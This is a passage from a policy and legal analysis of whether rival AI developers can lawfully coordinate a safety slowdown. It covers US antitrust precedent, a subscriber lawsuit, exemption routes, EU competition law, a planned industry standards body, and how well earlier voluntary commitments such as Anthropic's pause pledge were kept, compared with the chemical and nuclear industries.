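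Its more useful lesson is that rivals who set safety standards together may set them too low, because none of them has to worry that another will offer more protection. A lawful standard would let any company exceed the minimum. If the Accord's signatories instead agreed on a minimum level of monitoring and agreed not to exceed it, the public could end up with less protection than competition would have produced.

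*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the harder precedent for developers to overcome. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and make buildings and bridges less safe. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defence, holding that the rule of reason does not allow arguments based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". If competition endangers the public in some industry, Congress has to make the exception.

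A developer that defended a joint delay by saying that the AI race is dangerous would be making almost the same argument as the engineers. It could point out that the engineers' rule concerned prices, that their evidence of danger was thin, and that clients could inspect their work. A loss of control over an AI system could also harm millions of people who never bought anything from the company. These are good reasons for a public limit on speed, but the Court's reasoning leaves a judge little room to weigh them against a loss of competition.

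The decision is less of an obstacle to common tests. A company can still argue that a safety measure improves competition, for example because hospitals will buy more AI services once they can compare risks. But it has to explain how the measure makes the market work better, and a simple promise to delay would seldom meet that requirement.

### The lawsuit over 12 September

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, accusing them of making an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs want to represent other subscribers nationwide in a class action, and claim that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their argument that competitors may not "decide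 among themselves that competition is too dangerous" is close to the reasoning in *Professional Engineers* (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

The plaintiffs don't deny that AI may need to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes them calling Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety.

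The plaintiffs will have trouble proving an agreement. Courts do not infer one merely because rivals say or do similar things, and the only promise any of these rivals matched in September was to let in embedded evaluators, which each company can do on its own. Tom's Hardware reports that the plaintiffs date the coordination from a July statement by the leading laboratories. But employees signed that statement and addressed it to the government, so the companies can call it a protected petition. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, which may be hard because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 soon after the essay.

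The suit still has some merit. The four executives answered one another in public within a day, and old Supreme Court cases allow courts to find a conspiracy when companies knowingly accept an invitation to act together. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also been discussing safety privately for several weeks. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand records of those talks. No ruling appears to be public.

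The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used an investor call to suggest to his only major rival how they could end a price war. The comparison with Amodei's essay is loose, because he argues at length about public policy and asks for the government's help. But a chief executive who announced on an investor call that he would delay his next model by six months if Google did the same would be taking a real legal risk.

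### Does the industry need a waiver?

Amodei foresaw this problem in his September essay, where he wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between developers "or at least" enabled them. He said the government would not have to take part, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

A waiver for conversations would protect a meeting at which Anthropic and Google discussed a slowdown, but not necessarily the slowdown they agreed on there. Miller (2026) describes the request as covering talks about joint limits on the pace of development. By October, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond protecting conversations.

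OpenAI took a different position. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work, Huamani reports. Chris Lehane, the company's top lobbyist, thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could discuss safety without a waiver. He and Amodei could both be right, since Lehane was speaking of safety talks and Amodei also wanted limits on development. OpenAI's November proposal of common limits is much harder to fit within existing law than safety talks are.

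The government's response has been mostly hostile. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In his view, they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic, but *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) calls his remarks the first public sign of how the administration saw the request. Law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) attributes the "moat digging" charge to him as well.

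The Justice Department, which shares antitrust responsibility with the FTC, had sounded more flexible in April. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of its antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" as long as his team could still crack down on unlawful collaborations, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He was speaking about AI companies' collaborations in general, five months before Amodei's essay.

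Smaller developers and antitrust campaigners share Ferguson's suspicion. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing them. In the Washington Monthly piece *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

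Whether these critics are right depends on what the companies would agree to. If the three leaders only stopped training for six months, Cohere would have six months to catch up, so the pause would be unlikely to protect a monopoly. If they also created a certification that cost $50 million per model, they could easily afford it, but a smaller rival might not be able to. The concern about shutting out competitors therefore applies more to shared standards than to a temporary pause, although antitrust law generally allows standards more readily.

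In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which presents unattributed views from a group of antitrust experts. Most of the answers opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One expert warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *Professional Engineers* to argue that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade competition for safety. A third thought it best to regulate the developers in advance because they had shown that they lacked the right incentives. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

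These answers are a useful but small sample of expert opinion, and they leave the hardest case, a joint delay in training, unresolved. Guidance can reassure companies that want to share test results, but an agency can't make a joint delay lawful if the courts consider it unlawful.

### Four legal routes to a joint slowdown

The contributors' preferred form of guidance is the business review letter. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2014 the department cleared a platform for companies to share information about cyberthreats. Companies could seek a similar letter for a common AI test. One contributor asked for "prompt (!)" replies. But the department can later change its mind, and its letter doesn't bind courts, state attorneys general or customers. The subscribers could have filed their lawsuit even if the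 four companies had held such a letter. No letter on pacing appears to be public.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers limited protection to companies that do research together. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, explains the economic case for the Act, which is that research benefits others and a company usually can't capture the full value of its research. The Act requires courts to use the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days, it also limits damages to the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. In the earlier example, damages would fall from $180 million to about $60 million.

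The Act would suit a joint laboratory that developed better ways to monitor models, but it is poorly suited to pacing because it generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture. Anthropic and OpenAI could register a joint project on alignment, but a clause barring both from training a larger model until the project finished would probably fall outside the Act.

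Congress could exempt specified kinds of agreement from antitrust law. To protect the companies fully, the exemption would have to cover state antitrust laws and private lawsuits as well as federal enforcement. Lawmakers could attach conditions, such as an official at every meeting, published minutes and an expiry date. One existing model is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants an antitrust defence. Officials used it during the Covid pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Nobody has tested whether it could cover a slowdown in AI, and a president who rejects a slowdown is unlikely to try.

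A government mandate avoids the antitrust problem. If Congress required every developer to wait 60 days before using a new model for capabilities research, developers would be obeying the law and would not need promises from their rivals. A mandate would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary pact.

| Route | What it could cover | Who could still sue in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Safety talks, common tests | States, customers and rivals; the Justice Department if it changes its mind |
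| Cooperative research act | Joint safety research | Anyone, but usually only for actual losses |
| Statutory exemption | Whatever Congress specifies, including a joint delay | Nobody, if it covers state law and the companies keep to its terms |
| Government mandate | A compulsory wait or limit | Nobody over the wait itself |

Informal approval by officials does not give companies antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to support prices and argued that federal officials knew about it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not obtained approval in the way Congress required. President Trump's signature on the Accord would therefore not protect its signatories if they used a standards meeting to agree on training dates.

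### The European test

An exemption from Congress would have no effect in Europe. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition by their object or effect, expressly including those that limit "technical development". Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if the companies prove that it meets four conditions: it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions, and does not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

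If the leading developers agreed to delay training by six weeks to improve their security, they could argue that safer models are a form of progress and that users share the benefit. It would be harder to prove that the agreement was indispensable, because Anthropic chose a similar delay alone. The developers might answer that commercial pressure makes longer delays impossible without an agreement. The last condition would be the hardest to meet if every leading company joined. A short delay that left them competing on price and service would still have a better chance than an open-ended cap on capability.

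The European Commission has both allowed and punished agreements between rival manufacturers to limit their products. In 1999 it exempted an agreement to stop making the least energy-efficient washing machines, partly because it benefited the environment. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Unlike the carmakers' agreement, which held back better products, the washing-machine agreement removed the worst ones. A ban on AI models that fail a clear safety test resembles the washing-machine agreement more closely than a general promise to develop AI more slowly does.

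### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build a permanent body for the kind of cooperation least likely to violate antitrust law. The idea goes back to July, when Hassabis called for the United States to create an organisation, funded largely by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, The Straits Times reports.

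Reports have differed on whether the Standards Authority already exists. The most detailed account, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, cites people familiar with the matter. It reported in late September that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the name was still tentative and that the working group was considering candidates for chief executive. No launch appears to have followed as of early December, so the Standards Authority is best regarded as a plan.

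Stan reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. That could give the Accord's auditors the common standard they lack, and would go beyond the Frontier Model Forum's information sharing. Nobody has explained how it would enforce its rules.

The companies modelled it on FINRA, but the stockbrokers' self-regulator depends on legal supports that the planned body would not have.

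| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Registration with the SEC under a federal statute | An agreement between companies |
| **Membership** | Compulsory for most brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary; no law requires a developer to join |
| **Control over rules** | The SEC reviews rule changes and can impose its own | No government oversight planned |
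| **Penalties** | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not yet set out |
| **Appeals** | To the SEC, then to a federal court | None announced |

Compulsory membership matters most in practice. A broker that FINRA expels generally can't keep selling shares to the public, so it has to take an investigation seriously. An AI developer expelled from the Standards Authority could still train and release new models. It might lose some customers and perhaps face difficult questions from insurers or from officials buying software. The members could agree by contract to pay fines, but a company facing a large fine could resign instead.

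By supervising FINRA, the SEC protects members and the public from FINRA itself. It can overturn an unfair penalty or reject a rule that favours large brokers over small ones. The Standards Authority could copy some of this by appointing a majority of independent directors and letting companies appeal to outside arbitrators. Cohere would have more reason to trust a body with those features, though the body's dominant funders could still change them later.

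Supervision also affects antitrust liability. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut off two Texas dealers' telephone connections without giving a reason. The Supreme Court upheld the dealers' antitrust claim, partly because the SEC had no power to review such an order. Twelve years later, in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange*, the Court shielded fixed brokerage commissions, which the SEC could supervise, from antitrust liability. A standards body with no supervisor would be in the weaker position of the exchange in *Silver*.

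The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. According to Stan, that plan stalled when a draft executive order did not get enough support within the administration. An order could have given the body an official supervisor and some prestige, but only Congress could have made membership mandatory nationwide or exempted the body's decisions from antitrust law. California's 2025 proposal to have the state approve private certifiers would have made the state the supervisor instead, but without FINRA's power to discipline members.

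Even without a new statute, the body could gain some protection by following the procedures of established standards organisations. A 2004 law extends the research act's benefits to organisations that set voluntary standards through an open, balanced process with a right of appeal, but not to the companies that take part. A closed group of three developers would be unlikely to qualify.

Participants can't rely on the freedom to lobby either. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a standards association's meeting with new members who would vote down a plastic alternative. They argued that they were in effect lobbying government, since many states and cities adopted the association's code as law. The Supreme Court disagreed because people with a commercial interest had made the decision in a private body.

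The companies could give the Standards Authority more force by refusing to do business with developers that ignored it. Google, for example, could deny uncertified models access to its cloud-computing service. A company acting alone is usually free to choose its customers. But if the companies agreed to deny access, a developer that lost it could sue them for an illegal boycott, and the case would be harder to defend without a public supervisor.

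## Have developers kept earlier joint commitments?

Developers have been best at keeping the earlier joint commitments that already suited their business, and worst at keeping those where outsiders can see little of what they do. Only one of the earlier texts could have required a company to stop developing a model, and four of its most important signatories have since weakened their own versions of that promise.

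### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight non-binding commitments to the Biden White House, according to Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward people who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, to publish what their models can and can't do, to research risks to society, and to work on problems such as cancer and climate change. None of these promises limited the speed of development. The companies meant to keep them until regulation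 covered the same issues, but nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check so far in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text, and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator. The two disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, often because the wording was vague, and all four authors then settled those together.

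Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. Five of the six companies that signed the White House Accord in 2026 had also signed the 2023 commitments (xAI had not), and those five averaged 71%.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. But half of them passed because they had no audio or image models, so the commitment did not apply to them. The eight that had such models averaged 84%, which was still the best result for any commitment. Companies averaged only 34% on rewarding people who report flaws. They did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for weights as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure can be right, because with eleven companies at zero and none above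 66.7%, the average can't exceed 20.8%.

Every company published its models' capabilities, which it also had a commercial reason to do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The most safety-conscious companies may have been the first to join, so the gap does not prove that joining the Forum or signing early made a company behave better. The scores reflect which promised measures a company could document, including some it would have taken without any promise.

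### Undisclosed or undone?

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof of action, though the company may still have acted. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of their actions.

The average company could document 16 of the 30 indicators. If it had also met half of the remaining 14 without disclosing it, its real score would be 23 out of 30, or 77%. The study can't distinguish that company from one that met only the 16.

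Secrecy is a likely explanation for many of the zeros on model weights. Weights are expensive to develop, so developers have strong commercial reasons to protect them, and a detailed account of the defences would help a thief. Other companies on the list mostly did not develop models and had few weights to protect. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three indicators for weights, so a company can evidently publish something without giving away its defences.

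The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for constructive steps even when their other actions worked against those steps. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The true figure could therefore also be lower than 53%.

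A company's failure to act is easier to establish when an outside party is waiting for it to act. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute knew whether it had received access, regardless of what the companies chose to publish, though a delay of under six months isn't a refusal. Embedded evaluators would be in a similar position if they could say publicly when a company shuts them out.

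### The promise to stop, made in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further than the White House text. Sixteen companies agreed to them on 21 May 2024, at the start of a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu among the sixteen. Four more companies joined later.

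Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. If no safeguards could do that, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise, which could halt work on a model as well as its release, is stronger than anything in the 2026 Accord.

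Publishing a framework was part of the commitment, so a company that published nothing had broken it. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found just after the deadline that most of the sixteen had missed at least one component, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The count depends on what qualifies as a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published nothing suitable, and treats IBM and Samsung separately because their published documents were narrower or did not address severe risks.

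Twelve companies published frameworks, but most were thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These are hard standards for a young industry, but the median was also poor compared with what AI companies already do. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%.

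The weakest parts matter most for pacing. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Most wrote that they "may consider" significant steps such as pausing, or would take them "as appropriate". The Seoul promise to stop applies only once a model's risks exceed the company's own thresholds, so a company with vague thresholds may never have to admit that a model has exceeded them.

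Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote, and evidence of how companies acted is much scarcer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, and no standardised external audits exist. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say with confidence whether any company has trained a model that its own framework should have stopped.

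In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and companies' survey answers up to 3 June 2026. The institute isn't neutral, since it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but the graders are independent and most are academics. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades combine promises, conduct and disclosure, so they can't be read as compliance rates.

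The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, in which they promised to stop regardless of what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

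### How Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge

Anthropic's change is the best documented of the four. The company published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Under the policy, if a model could give real help with making biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards, and it would pause if it couldn't do so in time. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer includes the commitment to pause.

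Anthropic's old pledge was always weaker than it sounded, because it had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through the earlier versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Many people missed this, and Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was easy to mistake the pledge for a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for this.

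Anthropic's main reason for the change is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The public could then be worse off than if nobody had paused. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

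The thresholds had also proved hard to use. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends. A company that paused on this evidence would struggle to persuade governments or rivals to do the same.

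The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a higher threshold, because declaring that it had would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the higher security standards in time without pausing, potentially for years, or accepting restrictions with a similar effect.

The new policy divides Anthropic's plans into measures that it will take regardless of others and measures that it recommends for the whole industry. It still commits the company to delay development in two situations:

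- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own measures are at least as good.

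Neither situation is likely to arise often. Amodei puts the gap between the leading American companies at a few months at most, so a "significant" lead may rarely exist. The other situation requires strong evidence about every competitor, which Anthropic could hardly get without common standards and outside inspection. Anthropic itself decides whether either situation applies.

Williams and Freund agree that the collective problem is real, but they think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a pause pledge would have caused far more public outrage than publishing a report that admits to high risk. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to lower their own standards without adding anything in return. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder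 for it. Stuart Russell, one of the index's graders, says companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the update more favourably. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on overall risk, which also cover unreleased models that pose significant extra danger. In their view, an honest admission is better than a pledge the company would not have kept. They object, however, that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the new reports. Outside review is compulsory only under narrow conditions.

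The old policy did change Anthropic's behavior. Karnofsky believes the company made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than it would have without something like the policy. He thinks the written target gave many busy departments a reason to cooperate, which the work required. He is an insider defending his own work, but he also admits failures, such as a focus on protecting model weights that may have drawn effort away from basic security. Such promises may therefore help get a company to build safeguards even when they can't get it to stop.

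### What did withdrawal cost?

The change did little measurable harm to Anthropic. Its overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's index was C+ both before and after, although the institute urged it to reverse the decision. No regulator could fine the company for changing a voluntary policy, and investors still bought its shares in November. The change mainly damaged trust, as some people who had believed the pledge now put less faith in the company's newer promises.

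If breaking a promise costs a company little, every similar promise is less valuable from the start. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company expects to lose $50 million in goodwill if it withdraws a pledge to pause development and $2 billion in revenue if it keeps the pledge. It will withdraw, and rivals who can estimate these figures will know this when the pledge is made. The pledge would still hold for delays that cost less than $50 million, but those delays matter least.

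Criticising companies more severely for revising precise promises will lead them to make vaguer ones, as their lawyers already advise. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy in 2023 if he had known that people would treat any later loosening as dishonourable. Anthropic at least announced the change, explained it and kept the old versions online, but a company that kept its pledge on paper and quietly ignored it might have received less criticism.

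A partial solution is to make revisions easier to follow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more amendments between April and July 2026. The company publishes a change log and marked-up copies, but Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification. If a company had to give 90 days' notice before weakening a commitment, its rivals and the public would have time to respond.

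### The record since September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, soon after Amodei called for a slower pace, and OpenAI paused work on its most capable models later that month. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed a pre-training run and the full internal use of one frontier model, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. The Accord did not require either company to slow down.

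These delays are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument in February, since the company slowed down in November without waiting for its rivals. One explanation is that six weeks sets the company back much less than the years of delay that the old policy might have required. Karnofsky had also allowed that pausing alone to "sound the alarm" could sometimes be the best option. OpenAI's pause followed a specific failure of its safeguards, so it is good evidence that OpenAI will stop after an incident, but weaker evidence that it will slow down to prevent one.

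Release dates are weak evidence of whether development has slowed. Anthropic must have done most of the work on Claude Opus 5.5 before Amodei's essay appeared, so its release doesn't show that he was insincere. A training delay this winter will affect releases only months later. METR's October estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models is more informative than a count of releases, but it predates the November delay, so only a later measurement could show whether that delay had any effect.

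Some of the newer promises are not yet due. Anthropic's training delay runs into January, and its 14-day wait will not be properly tested until the company next trains a model that advances the frontier. The Accord's first deadline is 31 December. The Future of Life Institute's index covers none of these promises because its graders saw no evidence from after 3 June.

### Why did Responsible Care disappoint?

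Other industries have longer records of joint commitments, and the American chemical industry is the best-known cautionary example. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association responded later that decade with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Members agreed to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention, transport and relations with local communities. For years the association required no outside inspection and did not expel members for failing to follow the codes.

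Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in a 2000 paper, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used data from the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions, covering about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity because some chemicals are far more harmful than others in the same quantity. They then estimated how much a facility would normally emit given its size and line of business, and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that level.

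Members of Responsible Care reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to these benchmarks. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join, which suggests that some joined more to improve their reputation than to be held to the programme's standards. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties.

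Joining wasn't random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that the data did not capture. But a later study that allowed for companies' reasons for joining reached a similar conclusion. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used data from 1988 to 2001 on nearly 3,000 plants and estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

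In a companion paper, the same two economists found that participation reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and may kill its workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If AI follows this pattern, companies will be more likely to keep joint promises to protect their own systems than promises to give up a lead for everyone's benefit.

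King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required every factory to report the same data, whether or not its owner had joined. Nothing comparable exists for AI safety, so Wang and colleagues had to rely on what each company chose to publish.

### Why did nuclear operators do better?

The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Every company that operates a US commercial reactor belongs to it. About every two years, a team of roughly 20 people, including staff from other companies' plants, watches people work at each site. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The ratings are confidential, but the chief executives see one another's results at an annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

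Safety and reliability improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63% of its maximum output. By 2010 it typically had none and produced more than 91%, as INPO's president, James Ellis, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

These figures don't prove that INPO caused the improvement. They compare the industry with its own past, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), tightened its rules over the same period. Responsible Care's members could be compared with non-members, but no group of American plants stayed outside INPO.

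In the 1980s INPO's inspectors repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its management did little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, who recounts this in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), sees the regulator's power as essential to INPO's influence. Peer pressure had failed for years but became very effective once the NRC showed that it would close a plant.

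Even this system missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage in time, and the NRC later fined the owner $5.45 million.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House and Seoul commitments | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspection** | None by outsiders | Expert teams at every site about every two years | None required | Auditors that the companies hire |
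| **Penalty** | Expulsion possible but unused | Higher insurance costs, pressure from peers, possible referral to the regulator | Criticism | None stated |
| **Regulator behind it** | Enforced pollution law, not the codes | Could fine an operator or close a plant | None attached to the commitments | No federal agency supervises it |
| **Comparable public data** | Emissions, by law | Emergency shutdowns, output and radiation doses | Whatever companies publish | None required |

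Two industries are too few to separate the effects of inspection, penalties and a powerful regulator, because INPO had all three and Responsible Care had none in a strong form. Peach Bottom does suggest that inspection alone is not enough, because INPO's inspectors had found the problems long before anyone acted. The Accord's auditors could also be ignored if they report a fault to a board that doesn't want to delay a release. Their warnings may be harder to ignore in Europe, where the Commission can restrict a model.

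INPO also had an advantage that AI developers lack. In the 1980s most American nuclear operators were local monopolies, so a plant could tell others about an embarrassing mistake without losing customers to them. Each company knew that another accident like Three Mile Island, anywhere in the country, could close its own reactors. AI developers may share some of that fear after the attack on Hugging Face, but they still compete for the same customers, and a company that reports a dangerous flaw to its peers may reveal that its next model will be late.

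## Can a voluntary statement pre-empt mandatory rules in law?

No voluntary statement can override a state law in the United States, even if the president signs it. Pre-emption, the displacement of a lower government's law by a higher government's, requires federal law, and the Accord is not federal law. A signatory that hires an outside auditor this month must still submit its filings to California and, from January, its 72-hour incident reports to New York. Congress could override state law by passing a statute. Two proposals from 2026, a bipartisan House bill called the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers, would have done so.

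### What overrides a state law?

Article VI of the US Constitution ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. A federal agency's regulation can also override state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. The Accord is none of these, because Congress never voted on it, no foreign government is a party to it, and no agency issued it under a statute.

Pre-emption is express when a statute says which state laws it displaces. Courts must still interpret the wording, and they consider a state law's effect as well as its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), a federal statute barred states from adding to the federal rules for slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court ruled against California because the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated.

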